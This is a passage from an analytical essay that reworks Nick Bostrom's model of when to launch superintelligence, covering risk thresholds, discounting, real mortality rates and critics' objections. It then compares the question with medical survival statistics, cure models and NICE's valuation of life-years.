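| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If it falls fast, the work is soon done, and if it hardly falls at all, there is little to wait for. (One entry in the original table looks like a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, it gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

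A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, asked whether a government that reran the model every year would keep postponing the launch forever. It would not, because each year the risk is lower and the remaining wait is shorter. But Bostrom worries that real decision-makers might keep postponing. Whoever is in charge might also always be healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, but he is less sure of this if a single company or an international body had control.

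The same model shows how far a pause must lower the risk to be worthwhile. Take a 20% risk that is ten years away and a pause that delays it by five years. Without the pause, each person alive in year ten can expect 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years. With it, they live an average of 4.7 years during the pause, and 88% of them reach the end. If the new risk is p′, they can expect

4.7 + 0.88 × (1 − p′) × 1,400

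years. This equals 1,120 when p′ is just under 10%, so the pause must halve the risk before people alive today gain anything. If safe AI did not lengthen lives, they would gain from the pause as long as the risk stayed below 22.7%.

### What the extra years are worth

The 97% threshold is based on valuing a year lived a thousand years from now as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3%, a 1,400-year lifespan is worth 33 present years and an ordinary one is worth 18. This lowers the highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never to launch, from 97% to 44%.

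Discounting matters less to the timing. With a discount rate ρ, the threshold for launching at once becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r). A 3% discount rate lowers this threshold from 18.6% to 15.1% and lengthens the best wait for a 20% risk from eight months to 2.6 years.

If life after a successful launch would also be better, people have more reason to hurry, since waiting postpones the better years. This effect is limited because people must survive to enjoy the later life, however good it is, so they should still wait if the risk is high enough and falling. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a risk that falls by 10% a year.

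| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking rather than never launching | Risk below which it is best to launch at once |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, same quality of life | 97% | 18.6% |
| 3% discounting, same quality | 44% | 15.1% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 72% | 24.7% |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 94% | 32.4% |

Even an infinitely good life would raise the last figure only to 34%. When the difference in quality is large, discounting favours an earlier launch, because an impatient person is less willing to wait for the better life.

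Bostrom also allows that each extra year may be worth less than the one before. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He uses a standard utility function with a curvature of γ = 0.26, which is typical of estimates from health economics. The value of a life is then proportional to its discounted, quality-weighted length to the power 0.74. Doubling that length makes the life 1.67 times as valuable, so a person should take the gamble only if the chance of winning is at least 60%.

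With this curvature, a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the highest acceptable risk compared with never launching falls from 72% to 61%. The best wait rises from zero to 1.1 years for a 20% risk, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years for a 50% risk. The estimates of γ come from choices about ordinary lifespans, and it is unclear whether they apply to choices about lives lasting centuries.

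### Hurrying first and pausing later

The basic model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate and that superintelligence could be launched today. In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time before a deployable system exists from any pause between building it and launching it. He expects safety research to be most productive just after researchers get the finished system, because they can then test it directly and use it in their work.

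In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The first 3.6 months cut the risk by about 30%, and the first 1.3 years by nearly half. Many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, because progress slows at those points.

Suppose the system is five years away and safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year in the meantime. With a 3% discount rate, diminishing value and a doubled quality of life, the best pause after the system is built is nine months if the risk would be 20% today, and 1.3 years if it would be 50%. If decision-makers could also speed up development, in both cases they should build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than without any intervention. If the risk today were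 80%, they should not speed up development, and should pause for 2.2 years once the system exists.

Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." It assumes a burst of safety progress at the end. It also requires developers to stop once they have the system, when commercial and military pressure to use it may be strongest. Bostrom lists many ways pauses can backfire, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

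He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. The decision-maker first treats seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, which gives an average estimate of 50%. By the first test, about two months into the pause, safety work has reduced this estimate to 40%. Passing the test lowers it to 24%, and failing raises it to 64%.

Testing can therefore lead to an earlier or later launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Decision-makers who act on the results do better in both scenarios, because they can delay systems that look dangerous for longer and launch the others sooner.

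### How many people die while waiting

Bostrom's constant mortality of 2.5% a year fits an average of 40 years of remaining life, but it greatly overstates how many people will die in the next few years. The timing formula depends on those early deaths, not on how long people would ordinarily live, because people wait only until the launch.

He does not reconcile this rate with his own daily death count, which comes to about 0.8% a year. He tests other death rates, but these begin only when the system becomes available, and they correspond to a life expectancy of either 20 or 1,400 years. The following figures come from rerunning his formulas with actual death rates and are not his own.

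If 0.8% of people die each year, the risk threshold for launching at once falls from 18.6% to 6.4%, assuming the risk drops by 10% a year and there is no discounting. The threshold is lower because fewer than a third as many people die during each year of waiting as the original figure implies.

People alive today will have a higher death rate as they age, so more of them would die in each later year of waiting. Using the life tables to account for this changes the best wait from eight months to about nine years for a 20% starting risk, and from 9.4 years to about 16 for a 50% risk. For a 5% starting risk, launching immediately is still best.

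With this correction, about 5% of the people alive in year ten would die during the five-year pause, compared with 12% at Bostrom's rate. The pause would be worthwhile if it lowered a 20% risk to below about 16%, whereas at Bostrom's rate the risk would have to fall below 10%. If the pause lowered the risk to 15%, the average person would gain roughly ten years instead of losing 51.

The correction is smaller when people discount the future and expect a much better life after the launch, because impatience then gives them a separate reason to hurry. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the correction lowers the threshold for launching at once from 24.7% to 15.8%. The advice to hurry through the first stage is also weaker, but it still holds. If the risk falls by only 5% a year and no burst of progress is coming, hurrying is worthwhile when the risk is below 25%,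 instead of 37%.

The 97% threshold depends on how long people would live without superintelligence, but if the average person has 45 years left instead of 40, it falls only to 96.8%.

Death rates also differ widely from the average. If the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year, an 80-year-old with a 5.9% chance of dying this year would do best with an immediate launch if that risk is below 35%. For a 30-year-old with a 0.16% chance of dying this year, the threshold is 0.8%. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worse off would favour an earlier launch, partly because the old and sick have less time to wait.

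### If AI adds only a few years, or none

What people lose by waiting depends on how much life a successful launch would add. Bostrom considers a case in which it adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40. In that case, launching now is better than never launching only if the risk of catastrophe is below 33%. If a successful launch also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

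The best launch date changes too. At his 2.5% death rate, with a risk that falls by 10% a year and no discounting, immediate launch is best only if the risk starts below 6.4%. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is almost 11 years. If the launch adds nothing to people's lives, people alive today have no reason to take any risk, since delay always adds to the years they have.

The next table again uses the 20% risk in year ten. It shows how low the risk must be after a five-year pause for people alive today to gain from the pause. In the last column, the 20-year row assumes that AI adds 20 years to each person's remaining life.

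| What a successful launch adds | Break-even risk at 2.5% mortality | Break-even risk with the life tables |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for 1,400 more years | 9.7% | 16% |
| 20 years | 18% | 20% |
| Nothing | 22.7% | 23% |

If AI would extend lives by 20 years, then at actual death rates a pause that leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged has little effect on the expected years of life of people alive today. The argument that pauses take many years of life from these people therefore holds only if AI extends life by much more than 20 years, and does so soon after launch. If new treatments took 20 years to reach most people, many of those alive at launch would die before they benefited.

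The 97% threshold assumes that everyone would get the longer life, which some LessWrong commenters doubted. If only one person in ten got it, the average lifespan after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would fall to 77%. If only one person in a hundred got it, the threshold would be 25%, and the other ninety-nine would risk their lives for no extra years.

Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. People would then be about as likely to die during a fifty-year wait as they are now during a wait of less than ten years, so it could make sense to spend those fifty years making AI safer.

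Bostrom tests an extreme case, in which the death rate falls to a level that gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years as soon as a deployable system exists. If the system exists today and carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5%. People alive today would still have a reason to launch eventually, because he assumes that superintelligence would also make life twice as good. If its only benefit were longer life, which medicine would already have provided, they would have no reason to accept any risk from it.

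One commenter objected that the paper treats better medicine as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Including that likelihood would change even the first calculation. Suppose there is an even chance that ordinary medicine will give everyone 1,400-year lives thirty years from now. At a 2.5% death rate, the average person could then expect about 361 more years of life if superintelligence were never launched, and the highest acceptable risk from launching it would fall from 97% to 74%. At actual death rates, more people would live to see the breakthrough, so the acceptable risk would be even lower.

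Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. But he noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He also hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, another reason to pause late rather than early. In his view, wars and pandemics also count against waiting, but he would favour a much slower pace if humanity became safe from both ordinary death and collective disasters.

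### Longer lives and greater wealth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), as Bostrom summarizes it, studies a related choice, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction. The risk is the same in every year the AI runs, so the total risk grows with use, whereas in Bostrom's analysis it comes from a single launch. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner can accept a much higher total risk.

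Longer life can justify a much larger risk of extinction than greater wealth can. Suppose that even unlimited wealth would make each year of life only a sixth better, because people have already met their most important needs. That wealth would then be worth a one-off extinction risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Doubling people's remaining lifespan without making them richer would be worth a risk of up to 50%. Doing both would be worth up to 57%, only 7 percentage points more than longer life alone.

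Houlden (2024) is a forum post that explains Jones's model to non-economists and adds two things to it: economic growth that does not depend on AI, and safety progress from pausing and investment. Both make waiting more attractive. If people will get richer anyway, they gain less from AI, and if a pause makes AI safer, they can have the same benefits later at a lower risk. But someone who dies during the pause gets neither the later growth nor the benefits of safer AI, and if AI would greatly lengthen life, that loss is the main argument against waiting.

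### Objections to the calculation

The 97% threshold drew the sharpest criticism. Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure can also be read as the expected share of humanity killed. A LessWrong commenter therefore asked readers to imagine killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. In the model, this is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. The commenter thought the gamble was even worse, because the survivors of the killing could at least have descendants.

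Bostrom replied that the threshold was meant to show only that launching below it raises life expectancy under the model's assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people might differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the certain killing would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal outcomes. The first reply is fair to the simple model, but it fits less well with the abstract's conclusion that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting."

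The commenter answered that launch under the later models also carries large risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launch under the basic timing model comes when the risk is still 32%. Using actual death rates would lower this to just under 20%, after a wait of almost twenty years. That is still far more danger than most people would knowingly accept from any other technology.

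In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom attacks Bostrom's paper more broadly. He finds it reckless, though he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. He objects that it counts only people alive today and considers only their well-being, not their other preferences. He also accuses Bostrom of arguing for speed while leaving himself able to deny it by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

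Replying to similar criticism on LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible mixture of views, and that philosophers often study such parts separately. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but not of the paper's conclusion, which offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson. A policymaker who remembers only that phrase will not know that the calculation behind it leaves out future generations.

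Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what people want. He guesses, without citing a survey, that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a life of a thousand years. If he is right, no plausible adjustment for the diminishing value of extra years would make the model match people's preferences. Someone who refuses a 1% risk for 1,400 years of life either values that life barely 1% more than an ordinary one or cares about things other than how long they live.

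Jan Kulveit, another commenter, gave possible examples of those things. People want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world better. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he had set aside.

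An analysis of what existing people want can count a living person's wish for humanity to outlive them without giving any weight to people who do not yet exist. The model omits this wish only because it measures people's interests by the length and quality of their own lives.

Even a modest preference of this kind would delay the launch considerably. One commenter modified the basic model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the launch would come after almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Near the date that maximizes expected lifespan, waiting a few more years shortens it only slightly, while the risk keeps falling.

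Haggstrom also argues that nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of those exposed to it. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. Kulveit objected that in the surgery comparison, a social planner decides for the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks could inform it. For a launch of superintelligence, there is no single patient to ask, and an 80-year-old and a 30-year-old who each cared only about their own remaining years would give very different answers.

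## How medicine measures a cure against longer survival

Bostrom's surgery comparison concerns one patient and one operation. Medical researchers more often compare treatments across groups of patients. Sometimes one drug lengthens everyone's life a little, while another cures a few people and does nothing for the rest. Choosing between postponing a catastrophe and making it less likely is the same kind of problem, and statisticians have worked on the medical version for decades.

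### The area between two curves

In a typical trial, doctors give one group of patients the new treatment and another group the old one, and record when each patient dies. Each group then has its own survival curve. The area between the two curves is the average time that the new treatment adds. Trials usually end while some patients are still alive, so statisticians often stop at a fixed time t* and call the area under a curve up to that point the restricted mean survival time. In the notation of *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials*, the gain is

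∫ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt, with t running from 0 to t*,

where S₁ is the curve for the new treatment and S₀ the curve for the old one. If the new treatment kills some patients early and saves others later, the curves cross, and the gain may be negative for a short t* and positive for a long one.

The gain from the ten-year treaty is the area between a survival curve that drops to zero now and one that drops to zero ten years later.

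Suppose 100 patients will each die in a year without treatment. Drug A gives each patient four more years. Drug B gives ten of them forty more years and has no effect on the other ninety. Each drug adds 400 life-years, or four per patient, but most of the usual ways of reporting a trial would make them look very different.

| For 100 patients | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years added in the end | 400 | 400 |
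| Time by which half have died | 5 years | 1 year |
| Alive after two years | 100 | 10 |
| Alive after ten years | 0 | 10 |
| Life-years added within three years | 200 | 20 |
| Life-years added within ten years | 400 | 90 |

A ten-year trial would measure all of drug A's benefit but less than a quarter of drug B's. The rest comes over the following three decades, and researchers would have to estimate it.

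Patients must also be about 37 or younger to gain forty years from drug B, because older people have a remaining life expectancy of less than forty years. Curing ten 60-year-olds would add roughly 200 life-years in total, which would make drug A twice as good.

For extinction, a delay corresponds to drug A and a reduction in probability to drug B. If extinction is certain and immediate, and people would otherwise live another 40 years on average, cutting its probability by ten percentage points gives each person four more years in expectation. Postponing it by about four years does the same. The exact delay is 4.2 years under constant mortality, because a few people die during it, and about four and a half years with the life tables, which give people 45 years instead of 40. If extinction were less than certain, the cut equivalent to a given delay would be proportionally smaller.

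Drug B benefits ten particular patients, whereas a ten-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction gives everybody the same one-in-ten chance of a normal lifespan, so nobody can complain that only a lucky few benefit. But there is a 90% chance that nobody benefits, and someone who dislikes gambling with years of life may prefer four certain years.

### Why the median can miss a cure

Cancer trials have traditionally reported median survival, the time by which half the patients have died. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* explains that researchers long neglected the mean because a few long-term survivors skew it and because the median is easy to read off the survival curve. But the median depends only on when the first half of the patients die. Whether drug B gave its ten patients forty years or four hundred, the median would stay at one year.

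Trials of immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that stop tumours from suppressing the immune system, show how much this can hide. The CheckMate 067 trial randomly assigned 945 patients with advanced melanoma to ipilimumab, nivolumab or both drugs together. *Final, 10-Year outcomes with nivolumab plus ipilimumab in advanced melanoma* (Wolchok, Chiarion-Sileni and colleagues, 2024) reports the results after at least ten years of follow-up.

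| Treatment | Median survival | Alive at ten years | Alive at ten years if the death rate implied by the median had stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab | 19.9 months | 19% | 1.5% |
| Nivolumab | 36.9 months | 37% | 10% |
| Both | 71.9 months | 43% | 31% |

The median survival of 20 months with ipilimumab does not show that almost one patient in five lived for ten years. The median also stops changing once half the patients have died. *Long-Term Survival, Quality of Life, and Psychosocial Outcomes in Advanced Melanoma Patients* reports a median of 36.9 months for nivolumab at the four-year analysis, and six more years of data left it unchanged.

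For patients given both drugs, the survival curve is nearly flat where it crosses 50%, so a few more or fewer deaths would move the median by years. The 95% confidence interval for the median runs from 38 to 114 months.

A median date for extinction has the same weakness. Suppose there is a 90% chance that everyone dies in year ten, and an intervention lowers it to 60%. The median date is still year ten, although everyone's chance of living out an ordinary life has risen from 10% to 40%.

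### The mixture cure model

If some patients are cured and others only live a little longer, a single smooth curve describes neither group well. The usual remedy is a mixture cure model, which *Incorporating the possibility of cure into network meta-analyses* traces back about 75 years, to work by Boag and by Berkson and Gage. In the early version, cured patients never died. The modern version, as set out by Sweeting, Rutherford and colleagues (2023) in *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models*, is

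S(t) = S*(t) × [π + (1 − π) × Sᵤ(t)].

Here S(t) is the chance that a patient is alive after t years. S*(t) is the chance that ordinary causes have not killed them by then, which statisticians take from life tables for people of the same age and sex. π is the chance that the patient is cured. Sᵤ(t) is the chance that the disease has not yet killed an uncured patient.

The bracket starts at 1, because Sᵤ(t) starts at 1, and falls towards π as uncured patients die. If 40% of patients are cured, the curve eventually follows 0.4 × S*(t), which is the ordinary survival curve at 40% of its height. It flattens but keeps falling, because cured patients still die of other causes, such as strokes, accidents and old age. In CheckMate 067, 100 patients on both drugs were alive after three years with no sign that the cancer had grown. Ten years after treatment began, 96% of this group had not died of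 melanoma, but only 86% were alive.

It may be too optimistic to assume that cured patients die at the same rate as other people their age, because harsh treatment can leave lasting damage. *A new cure model that corrects for increased risk of non-cancer death* therefore allows them a higher death rate.

For AI, S*(t) is the survival curve of people alive today, π is the probability that the danger is gone for good, and Sᵤ(t) is the chance that the catastrophe has not happened by time t if the danger remains. If the hazard is a constant h, Sᵤ(t) is e^(−ht). If a pause ends in certain catastrophe after D years, Sᵤ(t) is 1 until year D and 0 afterwards.

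Suppose a ten-year pause delays an otherwise certain extinction and gives researchers a 10% chance of finding a permanent solution. Under constant annual mortality of 2.5%, people gain 8.8 years on average from the delay. A permanent solution would give them another 31.2 years on average, so a 10% chance of one adds 3.1 years in expectation, for a total of about 12. Most of the benefit comes from the delay, and the chance of a permanent solution would have to reach 28% to contribute as much. The earlier formula for a pause that postpones and lowers a risk gives the same numbers, with p at 100% and p′ at 90%.

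Prevention, like a cure, returns people to ordinary mortality. If safe AI also lengthened lives, that would change S*(t) but not π. Separating the two shows how much of a claimed benefit comes from removing the danger and how much from better medicine.

### A treatment that might have been a cure

Researchers cannot observe π directly, so they infer it from the shape of the survival curve. Early data may fit a cure and a delay equally well.

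Axicabtagene ciloleucel, or axi-cel, is a CAR-T therapy, in which technicians alter a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer and return them to the body. In the ZUMA-1 trial, doctors gave it to 101 people with aggressive lymphomas that had resisted other treatment. In the first report, they had followed the typical patient for 15 months. *Chimeric antigen receptor T-cell therapy for aggressive B-cell lymphomas* reports 52% survival at 18 months, whereas in an earlier study half of similar patients on chemotherapy had died within 6.3 months. Axi-cel was clearly better than chemotherapy, but it was unclear whether the survivors were cured or would relapse later.

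In 2018 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on what to fund, assessed the lymphoma treatment axicabtagene ciloleucel. NICE's committee slides, *Axicabtagene ciloleucel for treating relapsed or refractory diffuse large B-cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (2018), show that the manufacturer, Kite, fitted mixture cure models to the data. The estimated share of patients cured was 1% with a lognormal curve for the uncured patients, 50% with a Weibull curve and 53% with a gamma curve, all of which are standard choices. Kite used 50% and the independent reviewers used 40%. The committee thought true survival lay somewhere between the two sides' estimates, and it rejected Kite's assumption that long-term survivors would die no faster than anyone else. A special fund then paid for the treatment while doctors collected more data.

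Longer follow-up made a cure much more plausible. NICE's *Axicabtagene ciloleucel for treating diffuse large B-cell lymphoma* (2023) reports that the survival curve levelled off at about 45% after 26 months, and that estimated survival at five years was still 42.6%. Among patients whom the English health service had treated in the meantime, 45% were alive after three years. The reviewers agreed that the extra data had reduced the uncertainty about the share of patients cured, and NICE recommended the treatment for routine use.

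Vadgama, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Survival for Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy*, tested which models would have predicted this. They fitted many curves to the data available when every patient had at least 12 months of follow-up, and compared the predictions with survival at four years, which was about 44%. The worst model without a cure, a plain Weibull curve, predicted survival of only about 10%, which was 33.5 percentage points too low. The largest overestimate, from a model with a cure, was 8.3 points. Some cure models did badly on the early data, namely those that put the cured share very low, but by the later analyses all the cure models gave similar answers. Kite paid for the study and employed some of the researchers, who had an interest in showing that early data can justify optimistic forecasts.

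This does not establish that the patients are cured for life. The NICE reviewers noticed that the fitted curves ran above the observed one from about month 50 and so may overestimate long-term survival. In the melanoma trial CheckMate 067, 61 patients died more than five years after treatment began, 39 of them from melanoma.

Four or five years were informative here because untreated lymphoma kills quickly. Suppose a patient starts with an even chance of being cured, and that uncured patients die at a constant rate, half of them within 6.3 months. After t years, the chance that a surviving patient is cured is

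π / [π + (1 − π) × Sᵤ(t)].

If a patient has a 50% chance of being cured, and only 7% of uncured patients would be alive after two years, then surviving two years raises the chance that the patient is cured to 93%. If there is a 50% chance that the danger from AI is gone, and otherwise a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, then ten years without a catastrophe raise the chance that the danger is gone to only 52.5%.

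Years without a catastrophe may be even weaker evidence during a pause. If the danger lies entirely in the next step, which the pause forbids, then nothing would happen during the pause whether or not the danger had gone. Sᵤ(t) stays at 1, so the estimate of π does not change. Evidence that a pause had made the step safer would have to come from research, such as tests of new safety methods. Medical researchers can also follow a hundred patients and see 43 of them survive, but we can observe only one world, which either has a catastrophe or does not.

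Even long follow-up may not distinguish a cure from a small remaining risk. Sweeting and colleagues fitted seven models to data from German breast cancer patients followed for up to 7.3 years. Among patients with less aggressive tumours, five models estimated the cured share at between 58% and 67%. The best-fitting model estimated it at zero, because its curve for uncured patients was flexible enough to give them a low risk lasting decades. Sweeting and colleagues say the trial data cannot show whether a cure lasts beyond the end of the study, so doctors have to argue from biology and other evidence.

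A very small leftover danger would hardly matter to people alive today, as with the risk that remains after a time of perils. A disagreement like the one over axi-cel in 2018, when half the patients were cured in one model and hardly any in another, would matter to them.

### Counting from the wrong date

Survival after diagnosis also depends on when the diagnosis is made, and cancer screening can make it earlier. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever doctors do. If he is diagnosed when symptoms appear at 67, he survives for three years after diagnosis. If a screening test finds the tumour at 64, he survives for six. He now counts as a five-year survivor, but he still dies at 70. Doctors call the three extra years lead time, and mistaking them for longer life is called lead-time bias. Syriopoulou, Gasparini and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing lead time bias due to mammography screening*,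 used simulations to examine how the same effect distorts estimates of the life expectancy lost to breast cancer.

The mistake has reached public debate. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* describes how Rudy Giuliani, campaigning for the American presidency in 2007, contrasted an 82% chance of surviving prostate cancer in the United States with 44% in England. He blamed the gap on "socialized medicine", but it reflected American screening, and finding a cancer earlier does not by itself postpone death. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* criticises, on similar grounds, an English promise that 55,000 more people a year would survive for five years after diagnosis.

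The equivalent mistake with AI is to measure survival from an event whose date the policy changes. Suppose better safety tests reveal a fatal danger in year 2 instead of year 5, and everyone still dies in year 8. Survival measured from the warning rises from three years to six, but nobody lives any longer.

A pause invites a less obvious version of this error. Imagine that governments ban superintelligence today for ten years, when nobody could have built it for another seven. Chips and algorithms, which the ban doesn't cover, keep improving, and somebody builds superintelligence as soon as the ban ends. The ban delayed the catastrophe by three years, rather than the ten its supporters might claim, because the first seven years are lead time. Using the life tables, people alive today gain about 23 billion life-years instead of 80 billion. If the ban had also stopped progress on everything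 that superintelligence requires, the full ten years would count.

Screening can also mislead through overdiagnosis, the discovery of tumours that would never have caused harm. Suppose 100 people have dangerous cancers and 40 of them survive for five years. If screening also finds 100 harmless tumours, five-year survival rises from 40% to 70%, but 60 people still die. A regulator who blocked ten AI projects and counted ten catastrophes averted could make the same error, since some or all of the projects might have been harmless.

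*Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* describes two ways to avoid lead-time bias. Researchers can compare death rates among screened and unscreened people, or they can count survival from the day they assigned people to groups, which screening cannot change. Present-generation accounting uses the second method, counting everyone's years from one stated date. But we must still estimate when the catastrophe would have come without the pause, and we have no comparison group for that. The ZUMA-1 trial of axi-cel had no comparison group either, so researchers used records of earlier patients on chemotherapy, and NICE concluded in 2023 that axi-cel worked but that the exact size of its benefit was unknown. A pause has no comparable earlier cases, so the number of years gained has to be forecast.

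## How health systems price cures, and how far the comparison fits AI

A health service often has to decide what a treatment is worth before anyone knows how many years of life it adds. NICE divides the treatment's extra cost by the extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it is expected to add. Under the 2026 version of its manual, a cost below £25,000 per QALY is normally acceptable, and the case for a treatment must be stronger as the cost rises towards £35,000 and beyond. The limits exist because the budget is fixed, and money spent on a new treatment comes out of other patients' care.

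By default, NICE gives all QALYs equal weight. Before discounting, a year that a cure adds in old age counts the same as a year that a drug adds to a dying patient's life. In the earlier example, drug A gave 100 patients four extra years each, and drug B gave ten of them forty. If all those years are healthy, each drug adds 400 QALYs, and at £25,000 per QALY NICE could pay up to £10 million for either. NICE has made several exceptions to this rule, but only some favour cures.

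### Extra weight for the dying and the severely ill

From 2009 until 2022, NICE gave about 1.7 times the usual weight to treatments for patients who normally had less than two years to live, if the treatment added at least three months. A rule like this would give odd results for AI. If a catastrophe were due in 18 months, a treaty that delayed it by a year would get the extra weight. If the catastrophe were due in 30 months, the same treaty would not, although it would give people almost exactly as much extra life. A permanent solution would get the same 1.7 weight as the treaty, so the rule could not favour a cure over a delay.

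When NICE proposed dropping the rule, it said there was no evidence that society values end-of-life treatments more than others, but there was evidence that people value health gains more when the disease is very severe. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a London research organisation, also notes that British studies of public preferences typically found no support for an end-of-life premium.

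NICE therefore switched to weights for severity, which it measures by the QALYs that patients lose to their illness under existing care, discounted at 3.5% a year. The weight is 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs or at least 85% of the QALYs they would otherwise have had, and 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or at least 95%.

Someone with fifty healthy years left has about 24 QALYs to lose after discounting. If extinction were certain and immediate, they would lose all 24, and the weight would be 1.7. If extinction were certain but ten years away, they would lose about 15, and the weight would be 1.2. If there were a 20% risk of immediate extinction, the expected loss would be about 5 QALYs, too little for any extra weight. Extra weight would apply only at a risk of about 50% or more.

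The weight depends on the illness, not the treatment, so a delay and a permanent solution to the same danger get the same weight. But their order can matter, because NICE compares each new treatment with the ones already in use. For this person, a ten-year treaty would reduce the weight on a later permanent solution from 1.7 to 1.2.

Giving extra weight to some patients leaves others worse off. Suppose a treatment costs £40,000 per QALY, and the health service could otherwise have bought a QALY for £35,000. Other patients then lose 1.14 QALYs for each QALY the treatment provides, a net loss of 0.14. If the treatment's QALYs are given a weight of 1.7, the same purchase counts as a net gain of 0.56. NICE knows that such decisions can reduce total health and defends them on ethical grounds.

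How much extra weight the public would want to give severe illness is still uncertain. In NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), staff recommended keeping the weights unchanged and doing more research on public preferences, and NICE's *Questions from the public* (2025) describes that research as ongoing. NICE had designed the weights to displace no more care overall than the old rule did. ABPI (2022), the British drug industry's trade body, complained that some patients with end-stage cancer might therefore miss last-resort treatments.

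### Extra weight for very large gains

One of NICE's rules does favour cures. NICE accepts up to £100,000 per QALY for a small group of treatments for very rare diseases, and it gives the QALYs extra weight if each patient gains more than 10. The weight rises in equal steps from 1 at 10 QALYs per patient to 3 at 30, so a treatment that adds 30 QALYs per patient can cost up to £300,000 per QALY.

A rule like this would greatly widen the gap between delaying an otherwise certain extinction and preventing it. Prevention gives the average person 45 years, which would count three times. A ten-year delay gives 9.6 years, which would get no extra weight, so its value would fall from 21% to 7% of prevention's. The value of a twenty-year delay would fall from 41% to 25%.

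However, the weight depends on the average gain across all treated patients. Drug B's average gain is only four years per patient, so it would get no more weight than drug A. Similarly, removing a 20% risk of extinction gives each person nine years on average, which is too little to get extra weight. Even under NICE's most generous rule for large gains, removing a risk of extinction would get extra weight only if the risk were above about 22%.

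### Discounting long lives

Discounting usually works against cures. The table compares the total discounted life-years from giving one person forty extra years and from giving ten people four extra years each, if everyone would otherwise die now.

| Discount rate | One person gains 40 years | Ten people gain 4 years each | First total as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 100% |
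| 1.5% | 30.1 | 38.8 | 78% |
| 3% | 23.5 | 37.7 | 62% |
| 3.5% | 21.7 | 37.4 | 58% |

At a 3.5% discount rate, curing one person could never match giving ten people four more years each, because even an endless life would be worth only 29 discounted years. At 1.5%, a cure that added 58 years would be enough.

NICE normally uses a discount rate of 3.5%, but it may consider 1.5% if a treatment is for people who would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, is likely to restore them to full or near-full health, and has benefits that last for a very long time. The exception goes back to 2011, when a document on mifamurtide, a bone cancer drug, defined "very long" as normally at least thirty years (NICE, 2011). *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*, a review of appraisals up to March 2026, describes the lower rate as a way to better reflect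 the long-term benefits of potential cures.

Companies have found it hard to get the lower rate, partly because they have to prove that a cure lasts before anyone has had time to observe it. ABPI looked at one sample of appraisals and found none in which NICE had granted the rate. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* mentions uncertainty about long-term effects and doubts about whether patients would return to full or near-full health.

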